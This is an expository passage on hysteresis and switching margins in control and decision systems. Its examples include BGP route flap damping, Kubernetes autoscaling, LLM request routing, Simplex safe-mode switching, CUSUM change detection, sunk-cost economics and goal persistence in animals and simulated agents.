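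The router keeps a penalty for each route that a neighbour announces. By default, a Cisco router adds 1,000 for a withdrawal and 500 for a change in the route's details, such as the path it takes. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the penalty passes 2,000 and uses it again once the penalty has fallen to 750, or after an hour at most. The penalty is a decaying score, and the two thresholds work like those of a Schmitt trigger.

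The forgetting also makes the rule a timer whose length depends on the route's record. A suppressed route has to wait

15 × log₂(penalty / 750) minutes.

A route that fails three times at two-minute intervals reaches a penalty of about 2,740, and the router suppresses it for 28 minutes, which seems reasonable for a faulty link. But Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that routers could suppress a route for up to an hour after it failed only once.

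Their example has five routers, each connected to the other four. Router 1 leads to the destination, and a customer's router, X, is connected only to router 5. The sequence is as follows:

1. Router 1 loses its link to the destination and withdraws the route.
2. Router 5 still has routes on record through routers 2, 3 and 4. All of them depend on the failed link, but router 5 has no way to know this.
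3. Router 5 tries these alternatives in turn and announces each new choice to X. Then it runs out of alternatives and withdraws the route.
4. X has received three changed routes and one withdrawal. Its penalty is 3 × 500 + 1,000, or slightly less than 2,500 after some decay, so it suppresses the route.
5. The link recovers and router 1 announces the route again. X ignores it for at least 15 minutes and has no other way to reach the destination.

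The penalty was meant to count link failures, but it also counted the network's attempts to route around a single failure. Mao and colleagues simulated this for fully connected groups of different sizes. Without damping, every customer had the route back within 30 seconds of the new announcement. With damping, the wait grew with group size until it reached the one-hour maximum.

In the five-router network, repairing the link quickly could lead to suppression of a working route. If the link stayed down for more than 1,600 seconds, suppression did not occur, because the penalty had time to decay before the route came back. In the simulations, the outage lasted 500 seconds, and X continued to suppress the route after it was working again.

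Routers also have a dwell time, normally 30 seconds, between announcements of the same route. When Mao and colleagues shortened it to 5 seconds, recovery took longer because more of the failed attempts reached X and added to the penalty. They proposed ignoring a series of changes in which each route is worse than the one before, because a router produces this pattern while it works through its alternatives. This solved the problem in every network they studied.

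The official advice changed the threshold instead. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, recommended in 2006 that operators turn damping off. Later measurements showed that a few unstable address blocks caused much of the traffic: in one week in 2010, 3 per cent of the blocks caused 36 per cent of the messages at one router. A much higher threshold could therefore suppress the worst routes and leave most others alone. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, an internet standards document, give these figures from that week:

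| Threshold for suppression | Address blocks suppressed | Updates, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 4,000 | 3.42% | 74% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 89% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 prevents the suppression of 90 per cent of the blocks that would be suppressed at 2,000, and keeps about two fifths of the reduction in updates. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. A penalty of 12,000 takes exactly an hour to decay to 750. Routers cap the penalty, and a cap below the threshold would disable damping, so the Pelsser document requires manufacturers to raise the cap to at least 50,000.

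It also advises manufacturers not to change their default thresholds, because a change could disrupt networks that rely on them. As a result, many operators have kept the old settings. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) announced and withdrew test routes at set intervals and looked for networks that stopped passing on the changes. They found damping in at least 9 per cent of the networks they measured, mostly with the old defaults. Mosig explains in *Route Flap Damping in the Wild?!* that some operators use the defaults because they don't expect manufacturers to ship harmful ones.

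### Adding servers quickly and removing them slowly

Kubernetes, software that runs programs on groups of servers, can change the number of copies of a program as demand changes. It divides the measured load per copy by the target load and multiplies the current number of copies by this ratio. By default, it makes no change if the ratio is within 10 per cent of 1. *KEP-4951*, a Kubernetes design proposal, gives the example of 100 copies and a ratio of 1.07. The result of the calculation is 107 copies, but Kubernetes keeps 100.

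This tolerance is a deadband, but it also produces hysteresis because the number of copies persists. If the load needs exactly 100 copies, Kubernetes leaves any number from 91 to 111 unchanged. The number it runs depends on whether the load has recently risen or fallen.

Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler* describes a timer that applies only to reductions in the number of copies of a program. Before removing copies, the software uses its highest recommendation from the last five minutes. Suppose a program has 10 copies and a one-minute burst of traffic raises the recommendation to 14. Kubernetes adds four copies without this wait and keeps them for about five minutes after the burst, which uses about 20 copy-minutes of spare capacity. If it removed them at once and a second burst followed, users would have to wait while new copies started.

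Originally, a single tolerance applied to every program on a cluster, both for adding copies and for removing them. Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Configurable Tolerance* (2025) introduced separate settings for each program and direction, so operators can now choose a small tolerance for adding copies and a larger one for removing them.

### A new plan that moves almost everything

Adding four copies leaves the other ten unchanged, but replacing a whole plan can disturb nearly everything, even if the new plan is only slightly better. Cheng (2026), in *CacheRoute*, measured this at Meta for a system that distributes requests to a large language model.

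The simulated service runs chatbots for thousands of businesses. All requests from one business begin with the same background text, and a server that has recently processed this text can reuse the stored results. The system therefore tries to send a business's requests to the same server each time, without overloading any server. At regular intervals, a planner sorts the busiest businesses by traffic and assigns each in turn to the server with the least load so far. Because each assignment depends on the earlier ones, a small change near the top of the list can alter most of the placements below it.

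Cheng changed the traffic at random over six intervals and compared a new plan with the previous interval's plan. Recomputing the plan moved 94.5 per cent of the assignments, although only 1.1 per cent of the businesses needed a different number of servers. Keeping the old plan reduced the share of reusable text found in storage by only 1.0 percentage point on average and 3.0 in the worst case. It also increased the delay that the slowest 1 per cent of requests exceed, by 192 milliseconds on average and 858 in the worst case. Installing the new plan reduced the share found in storage by 13.6 points for a time, because most businesses had moved to servers that did not yet hold their text.

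On these averages, the new plan would lose more reuse than it gained in an interval if the 13.6-point drop lasted at full depth for more than about 7 per cent of that interval. In practice the drop shrinks as the servers store the new text, so the break-even time is longer. Cheng concludes that operators should keep the old assignments until keeping them would hurt performance more than moving would, but has not built a planner that does this. Such a planner would need a margin equal to the performance lost in the particular move, which a fixed percentage does not measure. It could also look for a plan that moves fewer businesses.

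### Entering a safe mode and leaving it

Some systems have a safe mode, in which a robot stops or a satellite points its solar panels at the sun and waits for instructions. Entering it needlessly wastes time, but failing to enter it when necessary can destroy the machine. If a crash is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 per cent.

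If a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, that alone justifies only a single low threshold for both entering and leaving safe mode. A stricter condition for leaving prevents chattering, as a thermostat's second threshold does. It is also justified because calm readings during safe mode are weak evidence that the danger has passed, since safe mode itself may be keeping the system calm. Designers therefore often make entry an override, which forces a switch at once regardless of any margin or timer, and require a sustained recovery before the system can leave.

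The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, switches between an advanced controller and a simpler, reliable baseline controller. The advanced controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe. A decision module therefore watches the system and gives control to the baseline controller before the system reaches a state from which the baseline could not recover. Versions that later return control to the advanced controller need a second test, called the reverse-switching condition.

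Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a wall. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and it checks its position ten times a second. It needs 2 metres to stop and covers 0.2 metres before the next check, so the baseline controller must start braking 2.2 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 1.9 metres per second and is 2.005 metres from the wall. At this speed, the stopping distance plus the distance covered before the next check is 1.995 metres. If the system used the same test to return control to the advanced controller, that controller would regain control with one centimetre to spare and lose it again at the next check.

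A reverse-switching condition could require enough room for the robot to drive for one second at its current speed and still stop. The robot would then brake to 0.2 metres per second, 22 centimetres from the wall, before the advanced controller took over again. This prevents the chattering, but the robot almost comes to a halt. The condition also has to account for what the advanced controller is likely to do, so the robot needs more room if that controller might accelerate.

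### A clinical agent that should be slow to relax

In *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar asymmetry into a program that monitors hospital patients after surgery. Every hour, fixed rules turn the patient's blood pressure, oxygen level and other signs into scores for stability, urgency and remaining reserve. The program combines these into a level of concern between 0 and 1. At 0.4 it recommends closer observation, and at 0.6 it calls for help. The language model only writes the accompanying notes.

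The thresholds are the same whether concern is rising or falling. The asymmetry is meant to come from how the program updates the three numbers, with bad news counting faster than good news. Subaharan and colleagues compared this design with a memoryless version and with plain smoothing, which moves each number 30 per cent of the way to its latest value every hour. These are the averages:

| Version | Largest hourly jump in concern | Hours from first elevated concern to escalation |
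|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.382 | 2.5 |
| Plain smoothing | 0.126 | 2.0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.223 | 2.3 |

The asymmetric version rose less abruptly than the memoryless one, but plain smoothing was steadier than both. The jumps varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 0.301, 0.091 and 0.187. The versions escalated at similar times. All the patients were synthetic. Another language model generated their histories, and the researchers then added noise to them.

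The arithmetic of smoothing explains much of the difference in jumps. The asymmetric version also has a momentum term, so at its fast rate the first update covers 64 per cent of the distance to the new value, compared with 30 per cent for plain smoothing. Multiplying the memoryless jump of 0.382 by these fractions gives 0.244 and 0.115, close to the measured 0.223 and 0.126.

The asymmetry was supposed to keep the program from relaxing too soon, but none of the three reported measures counts how often that happens. The published formula would not reliably prevent it, because it uses the fast rate whenever any of the three numbers falls. Stability falls when a patient gets worse and urgency falls when a patient gets better, so the fast rate applies in both cases.

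A patient whose blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing rate have been abnormal for some time has a concern of 0.68. If all the readings return to normal for one hour, the formula cuts concern to 0.24, below both thresholds. Plain smoothing would cut it only to 0.48, and the patient would stay under closer observation. The slow rate intended for recovery would cut it only to 0.52.

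## How wide the margin should be, and the delay it causes

A wider margin prevents more needless switches but also keeps the system longer with a candidate that is no longer the best. The right width depends on how much harm a needless switch does compared with a late one. Suppose a building has a gas boiler and an electric heat pump and needs only one at a time. Each is scored by its running cost in pounds per hour, and the control system switches only when the idle one is at least £2 an hour cheaper.

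### Three costs of a margin

The margin can cause an ongoing loss. If the boiler costs £11.50 an hour to run and the heat pump £10, the £1.50 gap is below the margin, so the boiler keeps running. If prices stay the same, the building overpays by about £13,000 over a year of continuous heating. The hourly loss can come close to the margin but never exceeds it.

A margin also delays the response to a real change. Suppose the boiler and the heat pump cost the same to run until the price of gas starts to rise, which adds 10p to the boiler's hourly cost every hour. The heat pump's lead reaches the £2 margin after 20 hours, and by then the boiler has cost £20 more than the heat pump would have. A sudden rise of £5 an hour would trigger the switch at once, because these scores are exact and up to date. When a score averages noisy measurements, even a sudden change takes time to show.

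Finally, the system may never make improvements that are each smaller than the margin. Suppose the boiler has ten settings, and adjusting any one of them would save 50p an hour. If the system treats each adjustment as a separate rival, it rejects all ten and misses a saving of £5 an hour, more than twice the £2 margin. It would accept them if it compared them as a single package. Gradual improvements to one rival do add up. If the heat pump becomes 50p an hour cheaper each month, its lead reaches £2 in the fourth month, because the system compares it with the boiler, not with last month's heat pump.

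A small, constant gap can cause either a delay or a standing loss, depending on the score. If the system totalled all costs since the start, a gap of £1.50 an hour would add up to a fixed margin of £300 after 200 hours. But it would never reach a 20 per cent margin, because the boiler's total would always be 15 per cent above the heat pump's.

### Detecting a change with the CUSUM test

With noisy scores, the system has to decide how much evidence it needs before it treats a rival as better. Statisticians have studied the same problem as the detection of a change in a stream of data. Their standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Applied to switching, it works as follows:

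1. At each step, measure the evidence for the rival, which is positive if the rival did better than the incumbent and negative if it did worse.
2. Add this to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Switch when the sum reaches a threshold.

Without the reset, this would be the additive rule applied to running totals. An incumbent that had long done better would have a large lead, and the rival would have to close all of it and then get ahead by the margin. The reset discards that lead, so the threshold is still a margin, but the test measures it from the rival's lowest point instead of from a tie.

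Suppose the evidence has a variance of 1 per step. It averages −0.5 per step while the incumbent is better and +0.5 once the rival is better. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2015), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, give formulas for a Brownian approximation, which treats the sum as moving continuously instead of in steps. For this example and a threshold h, they become:

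- average time to a false switch = 2(e^h − h − 1);
- average delay after a real change = 2(e^(−h) + h − 1).

| Threshold | Average delay (steps) | Average time to a false switch (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 285 |
| 7 | 12 | 2,177 |
| 10 | 18 | 44,000 |
| 15 | 28 | 6.5 million |

After a real change the sum climbs by 0.5 per step on average, so each extra unit of threshold adds about two steps of delay. Before the change, the sum falls on average and only noise can raise it to the threshold, so each extra unit makes false switches about 2.7 times rarer. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 therefore adds 10 steps of delay and makes false switches about 155 times rarer. The delays in the table are for the worst case, in which the sum is at zero when the change happens.

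When a computer checks the sum only once per step, the delay and the time between false switches are both longer than in the approximation. This is because a continuous sum can cross the threshold and fall back between two checks. *XCHART Statement*, part of a 1999 manual for the statistics software SAS, lists computed values for normally distributed steps. At a threshold of 5, the delay is 10.4 steps and a false switch happens every 931 steps on average, compared with 8 and 285 in the approximation. A standard correction adds 1.166 to the threshold before applying the formulas, which gives 10.3 and 938 steps. The trade-off between delay and false switches hardly changes. In the SAS table, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 adds two steps of delay and makes false switches 2.7 times rarer.

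The same table shows what happens when the evidence is weaker or stronger than the designer expected. These figures are for a threshold of 5:

| Average evidence for the rival, per step | Average steps before switching |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 931 |
| −0.25 | 142 |
| 0 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 |

When two candidates are equally good, the system switches between them every 38 steps on average. Raising the threshold to 6 only increases this to 51 steps, because the waiting time grows roughly with the square of the threshold when the evidence has no average drift. Subtracting an allowance of 0.5 from the rival's evidence at every step is more effective, and increases the interval to 931 steps. But a rival whose evidence averages 0.5 then takes 38 steps to replace the current candidate instead of 10, and the system may go hundreds of steps without switching to a slightly better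 rival, which makes the loss nearly continuous.

With several rivals, the system can run one CUSUM test for each and switch to the first rival whose test reaches its threshold. Zhang and colleagues proved that this method is close to optimal for detecting the earliest change in several streams of data with correlated noise when false alarms are rare. Ten rivals can cause up to about ten times as many false switches as one. Raising the threshold by ln 10, or 2.3, compensates for this and adds about 4.6 steps of delay.

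### Choosing the threshold

The costs of delay and of false switches determine the best threshold. Let the cost of one step of delay be 1, the cost of a false switch F, and the chance of a real change at each step r. For thresholds that are not too small, the average cost per step is roughly

F · e^(−h)/2 + 2h · r.

This is lowest at h = ln(F/4r). Suppose a real change happens every 1,000 steps and a false switch does as much harm as 20 steps of delay, mostly because the system then uses the wrong candidate until the test switches it back. The best threshold is then ln 5,000, or 8.5, which gives a delay of 15 steps and a false switch about every 10,000 steps. If F is really twice the designer's estimate, the threshold should be only 0.7 higher, so a rough estimate of F is usually good enough.

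*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no test for detecting a change has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, given a limit on false alarms. In 1971 Lorden therefore looked for the test with the shortest worst-case delay, and showed that CUSUM comes close to that delay when false alarms are rare. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal in the Brownian case.

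This result assumes that every step of delay does the same harm. If a controller is failing, the error may grow exponentially, and each step of delay then does more harm than the one before. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) reports that CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best test if the damage builds up too quickly compared with the evidence. A modified CUSUM test is optimal when the harm grows exponentially with the delay. A simpler protection is an override that switches as soon as the error passes a safe limit.

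### How old evidence delays a switch

The running totals of adaptive control keep the incumbent's lead, which can make the delay very long. Suppose there are two models, A and B. The right model adds 1 to its total at every step, the wrong one adds 5, and the margin is 10 per cent. A is right for the first 1,000 steps, so its total is 1,000 and B's is 5,000. Then the process changes and B becomes right. After n more steps, the system switches if

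1,000 + 5n ≥ 1.1 × (5,000 + n).

This simplifies to 3.9n ≥ 4,500, so the switch comes 1,154 steps after the change. The delay is proportional to how long A had been right. If A had been right for a million steps, the delay would be more than 1.15 million steps.

Now let the system forget old errors, so that an error made s steps ago counts only e^(−s/100) times as much as a new one. This is a memory of about 100 steps. Before the change, A's score settles at about 100 and B's at about 500. Afterwards the scores move towards each other's old values:

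- A's score = 500 − 400e^(−n/100);
- B's score = 100 + 400e^(−n/100).

The system switches when A's score is at least 1.1 times B's, which happens when e^(−n/100) has fallen to 390/840. That takes 100 × ln(840/390), or about 77 steps, and the delay would be practically the same if A had been right for a million steps. If each score were instead the sum of the last 100 errors, the system would switch after 54 steps.

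The same calculation for other margins gives these delays:

| Margin | Score that never forgets | Score with a 100-step memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 steps | 70 steps |
| 10% | 1,154 steps | 77 steps |
| 50% | 1,858 steps | 105 steps |
| 100% | 3,000 steps | 139 steps |
| 300% | 19,000 steps | 300 steps |
| 400% or more | Never | Never |

At a margin of 10 per cent, most of the delay comes from the old evidence. Even a memoryless rule would need 1,000 steps to switch, because its scores still include that evidence.

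A margin of 400 per cent requires A's score to be at least five times B's before the system switches to B. After the change, A's errors are exactly five times B's, but both scores still include some errors from before it, when A was better, so the ratio approaches five without reaching it. A multiplicative margin must therefore be smaller than the relative difference in errors that the designer wants the system to detect. A fixed margin can also be too wide if the score discounts old errors. With a 100-step memory, the difference between the scores never reaches 400, so a fixed margin of 400 would prevent the switch. Without discounting, the difference grows by 4 at every step and eventually reaches any fixed margin.

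### Stopping and responding pull against each other

The proof that switching eventually stops relies on scores that never fall. These scores accumulate history, so switching responds more slowly to a change that comes late.

Forgetting keeps the response fast, but switching may then never end. For two equally accurate models with independent Gaussian errors, a 10 per cent margin eventually stops the switching without forgetting. With a 100-step memory, the typical difference between the scores stays at about 14 per cent, and it keeps exceeding the margin in both directions. For two models and these settings, the bound of Hespanha and colleagues guarantees only that switches are at least 4.8 steps apart on average. A memory of 1,000 steps would reduce the typical difference to 4.5 per cent and make switches much rarer, but the delay after a real change would rise from 77 steps to 767.

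CUSUM has the same limitation. In the example with models A and B, the evidence for B is 4 per step after the change, so a CUSUM test with a threshold of 40 would switch after 10 steps, however long A had been right. But with noise, the average time to a false switch is finite, so false switches never stop. If the process keeps changing, a system that follows it has to keep switching anyway, so a guarantee that switching ends is useful only for a process that eventually stops changing.

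Landau and colleagues describe this trade-off for the pulley machine. Giving recent errors more weight makes the computer respond quickly to a new load, but a brief disturbance can then trigger a switch to a worse controller. In one experiment they chose a forgetting rate that reduced an old error's weight by 63 per cent every ten samples, or half a second. Such a short memory was less risky on this machine because they had designed the control loops to tolerate fast switching.

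Another option is to forget only when the errors suggest that something has changed. *A Numerical Investigation of Indirect Adaptive Predictive Control with Structure-Informed Nonlinear Regressors* (2026) tested this in simulations of controllers that adjust one model instead of switching between several. After an abrupt change, constant and error-triggered forgetting both led to smaller late tracking errors than no forgetting. In a run without noise, the controller with constant forgetting recovered in 5.8 seconds, while the one with triggered forgetting did not complete the recovery test. When the process drifted gradually, the trigger first acted about 25 seconds after the drift began. A trigger needs its own threshold, and a slow change takes longer to reach it, as in the example of the rising gas price.

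### When switching itself costs money

A margin can be worthwhile even if the scores are perfectly accurate, because switching can have what economists call a sunk cost. For example, changing from the boiler to the heat pump might waste fuel and wear out parts, and changing back wouldn't recover that cost.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses sunk costs to explain why firms seem to ignore the standard theory of investment. Under that theory, a firm should invest once the price of its product rises above its long-run average cost, and close when the price falls below its average variable cost, the cost it could avoid by stopping production. In practice, firms wait for much higher prices before they invest, and they stay open through long periods of losses. Dixit compares the opportunity to invest to a financial option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A firm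 that waits can still invest later, when it knows more about where the price is going, while staying open lets a firm avoid paying the entry cost again if the price recovers.

This produces hysteresis between two modes, open and closed. A temporary rise in price can bring a firm into a market, and the firm may stay after the price falls back to its old level. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (1991), Dixit derived approximate formulas for the range in which firms should do nothing, and used them to explain why hysteresis matters even when little of the cost is sunk.

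### The cube-root rule

A simple version of the problem has an exact solution. Let X be the boiler's hourly cost minus the heat pump's. X follows a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, and its variance grows by σ² per hour. Each switch costs K. The system switches to the heat pump when X rises to b and back to the boiler when X falls to −b, so the margin is b. The best b minimises the average cost of switching plus the average loss from using the more expensive machine.

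To make the averages finite, suppose that X turns back whenever it reaches distant limits at L and −L. Over a long time, it then spends equal time at every level between them. The calculation has three steps:

1. When X is at a level x between 0 and b, the boiler is the more expensive choice. The system is using it only if X was at −b more recently than at b, which has a probability of (b − x)/2b. Multiplying this by the loss x, averaging over all levels, and adding the equal loss from using the heat pump at the wrong times gives b²/12L per hour.
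2. X takes 4bL/σ² hours on average to get from −b to b, and the same to get back. Switching therefore costs σ²K/4bL per hour.
3. Multiplying the sum of the two costs by 12L gives b² + 3σ²K/b. The limit L has dropped out of the choice of b. The expression is lowest where its slope, 2b − 3σ²K/b², is zero.

The best margin is therefore

b = (3σ²K/2)^(1/3).

Suppose X typically moves by 50p in an hour, so σ² is 0.25, and each switch costs £72. The best margin is then £3 an hour. If a switch costs £9, one eighth as much, the best margin is £1.50, half as wide. Even a switching cost of 7p, about a thousandth of £72, justifies waiting to change over until the heat pump is 30p an hour cheaper.

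The cube root comes from comparing two times. A lead of b recovers the switching cost K in K/b hours, while a random walk typically takes about b²/σ² hours to wipe out that lead. Switching makes sense only if the lead is likely to last long enough to recover the cost, so the two times should be similar. This makes b³ roughly proportional to σ²K. In the £72 example, the two times are 24 and 36 hours.

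Nearly all of this margin is due to uncertainty about how the gap between the two costs will change. If the gap never changed, any lead would eventually repay the £72. Even if that money could otherwise earn 5 per cent interest a year, a lead of only about 0.04p an hour would justify the switch. The formula ignores interest, and including it would make the best margin slightly wider.

The margin does not have to be exact. Any value within 25 per cent of the best one raises the combined loss by less than 8 per cent. The increase is 42 per cent at half the best width and 67 per cent at twice the best width. As the margin approaches zero, the loss from switching grows without limit.

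The cube-root rule depends on leads that last. Suppose X takes a new, unrelated value every hour, equally likely to favour either machine. The present lead then gives no information about the next hour, so a switch is worthwhile only if the gain within the current hour covers its full cost. The best margin is K for one hour's use, whatever the variance, and cutting K to one eighth cuts the margin to one eighth. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, similarly finds that for a broad class of random processes, larger sunk costs tend to widen the band, but the effect of greater volatility depends on the process. A designer should therefore check how long leads usually last before using the cube-root rule.

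### Paying to change an estimate

Switching costs are closely related to change detection. In *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests*, Cohen, Henckel and colleagues (2018) consider someone who must act on an estimate, such as an investor estimating the return on a share. New data continually change the best estimate, but each change to the estimate in use costs λ, for example in trading fees. The loss from using an outdated estimate is Γ times the square of its distance from the best one.

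The investor should leave the old estimate in place until the best one has moved away by some distance b, and then adopt the best one. If the best estimate moves as a random walk with variance v per step, it takes about b²/v steps to reach the edge of the band, so changes cost λv/b² per step. The average squared distance inside the band is b²/6, which costs Γb²/6 per step. The sum is lowest at

b = (6λv/Γ)^(1/4).

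The fourth root makes the band even less sensitive to cost than the cube root, so a cost one sixteenth as large only halves the band. The roots differ because the investor adopts the best estimate when it reaches the edge of the band, which returns the distance to zero, so the estimate never moves beyond the edge. The difference between the boiler and the heat pump can move far outside the band, where the choice is obvious and no switching is needed. Widening the band therefore reduces the number of changes to an estimate more than it reduces the number of switches between two machines.

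As data accumulate, each new observation moves the best estimate less, and the band narrows. Cohen and colleagues show that when the quantity being estimated is constant, the band's width remains a fixed multiple of the estimate's standard error. The investor therefore behaves like a statistician who keeps a hypothesis until a standard test rejects it. Tripling the cost of a change in their formula has the same effect as moving the test from the 5 per cent level to the 1 per cent level.

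The multiple also depends on how noisy the data are. With noisier observations, the investor should change the estimate after a gap of fewer standard errors. Noisy data move the best estimate more slowly, so a gap is likely to last longer and cost more if the investor ignores it.

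## Persistence between goals in animals, robots and agents with intentions

Switching has drawbacks for animals too, often time lost to walking. Suppose an animal is both hungry and thirsty, and the food is four minutes' walk from the water. The candidates are eating and drinking, and each one's score is the strength of the need behind it, so here the higher score wins. A memoryless animal goes to the food if hunger is stronger. After a few mouthfuls thirst is stronger, so it walks to the water, takes a few sips and walks back. Researchers call this dithering, and it happens because serving a need weakens it, so the incumbent keeps lowering its own score.

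A margin lengthens each visit. If eating or drinking removes one unit of need a minute and the margin is m units, each visit lasts 2m minutes, because the difference between the two needs has to go from m in one direction to m in the other. With a margin of 1, the animal eats or drinks for two minutes between four-minute walks, so it walks for two thirds of the time. With a margin of 8, it walks for a fifth of the time. If the walk took eight minutes, the margin would have to be 16 to keep that share at a fifth.

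The drawback of persistence is that one need grows large while the animal serves the other. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) measures the harm by adding the squares of the two needs. Needs of 50 and 50 give 5,000, while 42 and 58 give 5,128. If switching took no time, the best policy would be to serve the larger need until the two were equal and then alternate as fast as possible, as the memoryless rule does.

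### Appetite that grows with eating

Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida proposed a mechanism for persistence in 1985. As Marshall and colleagues, who include Houston, restate it, the animal does whatever it has the stronger tendency to do, and

tendency = deficit + feedback.

The deficit is how much food or water the animal lacks. The feedback grows as the animal reduces the deficit, and fades by itself:

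rate of change of feedback = β × (rate at which the deficit falls) − α × feedback.

If eating removes 0.2 units of deficit per unit of time, with β = 2 and α = 1, the feedback at first grows by 0.4 per unit of time while the deficit falls by 0.2. The tendency to eat therefore rises even as the animal gets less hungry. The feedback then levels off at 0.4, after which the tendency falls with the deficit. The animal leaves when its food deficit is about 0.4 below its water deficit. This additive margin equals β × 0.2/α and builds up during the first part of a meal.

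The feedback also fades when something interrupts the meal. Suppose the feedback is 0.4 and the water deficit is 0.2 larger than the food deficit. The animal goes back to eating after a short interruption, but after more than 0.69 time units the feedback has dropped below 0.2 and the animal drinks instead. Houston and Sumida wanted to explain what animals do after interruptions of different lengths. They found that their model fitted such data about as well as an older one by Ludlow, in which the current activity inhibits the others.

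Marshall and colleagues added travel time, during which the animal can reduce neither deficit, and let each tendency suppress the other. They simulated many combinations of travel time and interruption rate, varying each tenfold. In every combination, the best settings included this cross-inhibition at a strength greater than α, the rate at which a tendency returns to the level of its deficit. Subtracting one tendency's equation from the other's explains why, since the gap between them grows at a rate equal to the inhibition minus α. When inhibition exceeds α, a small lead therefore grows, as in a Schmitt trigger, until the neglected deficit is large enough to reverse it.

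The best settings varied unpredictably with travel time, so the simulations give no formula for the right amount of persistence at a given distance. Precise tuning mattered little, however, because all settings with strong enough cross-inhibition came within 3 per cent of the best result, while the worst settings were on average more than 12 per cent away. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments on real animals, including grasshoppers and locusts, in which moving foods farther apart led to longer visits and fewer switches.

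Mice persist with a goal even when neither choice is nearer. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023), hungry and thirsty mice chose freely between food and water at equal distances. They made long runs of one choice and switched at random moments. Recordings from many parts of the brain showed a lasting goal state that predicted the coming choices. The data fit a model in which this state moves like a ball jittering in a landscape with valleys for the goals, whose depths change as the needs change. In this model, a mouse's needs make a switch more or less likely but don't set an exact point at which it happens.

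### Latches and interruptions

Designers of robots and game characters build in persistence with a latch, which keeps a goal active after the need that triggered it has passed. Like a thermostat, a latched agent uses two thresholds. It starts eating when its energy falls below one and stops only when its energy reaches a higher one. While simulating the social life of primates, Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, found that a latch can waste time after an interruption. An agent that has almost finished grooming may lose its partner and spend five minutes finding another, though it needed only five more seconds of grooming.

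The simulated agents had four activities. Eating and drinking had the highest priority, because an agent died if either store ran out. Grooming came next, and agents explored when nothing else was pressing. The stores for eating, drinking and grooming each lost 0.1 units per time step and gained 1.1 while the agent served them, and each activity started when its store fell below 200. The agents moved 2 pixels per step in a world 600 pixels square whose opposite edges joined, so a journey could take up to 212 steps. Each of the 15 trials ran five agents for 5,000 steps. The measure of success was the number of steps spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring rather than searching and travelling.

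Without a latch, agents stopped eating as soon as the store was back at 200, which left a surplus of at most 0.9 units, enough for nine steps. Only 886 of their 5,000 steps were productive, and they spent all of those eating and drinking. A latch of 10 units hardly helped, because a single long journey uses 21 units. A latch of 100 units raised the number of productive steps to 3,498, of which 2,037 were spent exploring.

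Rohlfshagen and Bryson interrupted the agents by making them leave their present source and find another. Agents with a strict latch kept pursuing the same goal until the store was full. Agents with a flexible latch reconsidered at each interruption, and dropped the goal if the store was already above the threshold for starting it.

| Interruptions per activity | Strict latch: productive steps | Of which exploring | Flexible latch: productive steps | Of which exploring |
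|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,498 | 2,037 | 3,498 | 2,037 |
| 1 | 2,627 | 1,119 | 3,195 | 1,723 |
| 3 | 1,493 | 57 | 2,906 | 1,458 |
| 5 | 1,028 | 0 | 2,666 | 1,222 |

With five interruptions, strict persistence lost 71 per cent of the productive steps and flexible persistence lost 24 per cent. An agent one unit short of full could walk 212 steps to another source, use up 21 units on the way, and then have to eat for 22 steps instead of one. Rohlfshagen and Bryson also tried letting agents quit only once they had filled a quarter, half or three quarters of the latch. With five interruptions, the three-quarters rule gave 1,923 productive steps, fewer than reconsidering after every interruption.

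In a less artificial version, food and water were placed at random and ran out as the agents used them. With a latch of 100 units, the strict agents had 2,131 productive steps and the flexible ones had 2,697. With a latch of 10 units, flexibility made no significant difference because there was little left to finish.

A strict latch could also be fatal. In one test, agents began eating or drinking only when a store had fallen to 40 units, which was too late for safety, and each activity was interrupted twice. Agents with a strict latch were dead for an average of 4,551 of the 5,000 steps, compared with 861 for those with a flexible latch. Rohlfshagen and Bryson then added an override that let an agent stop drinking to eat, or stop eating to drink, once the neglected store fell to 20 units, roughly the amount used on one long journey. The override reduced the average time dead to 417 steps.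 When each activity was interrupted only once, however, it raised the average from 0 to 60, so the override could itself cause harmful switches.

All these interruptions removed the agent from its source, which made resuming harder. The results therefore don't show that an agent should reconsider after a noise that leaves the food where it was. *Top-down regulation of ingestive behavior fragmentation* (2026) describes feeding mice that briefly look around or move, and then either resume at once or end the meal. The intervals before pauses and before endings followed the same distribution, which suggests that one process produces the interruptions and that each can lead to either outcome.

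### Filtering new options

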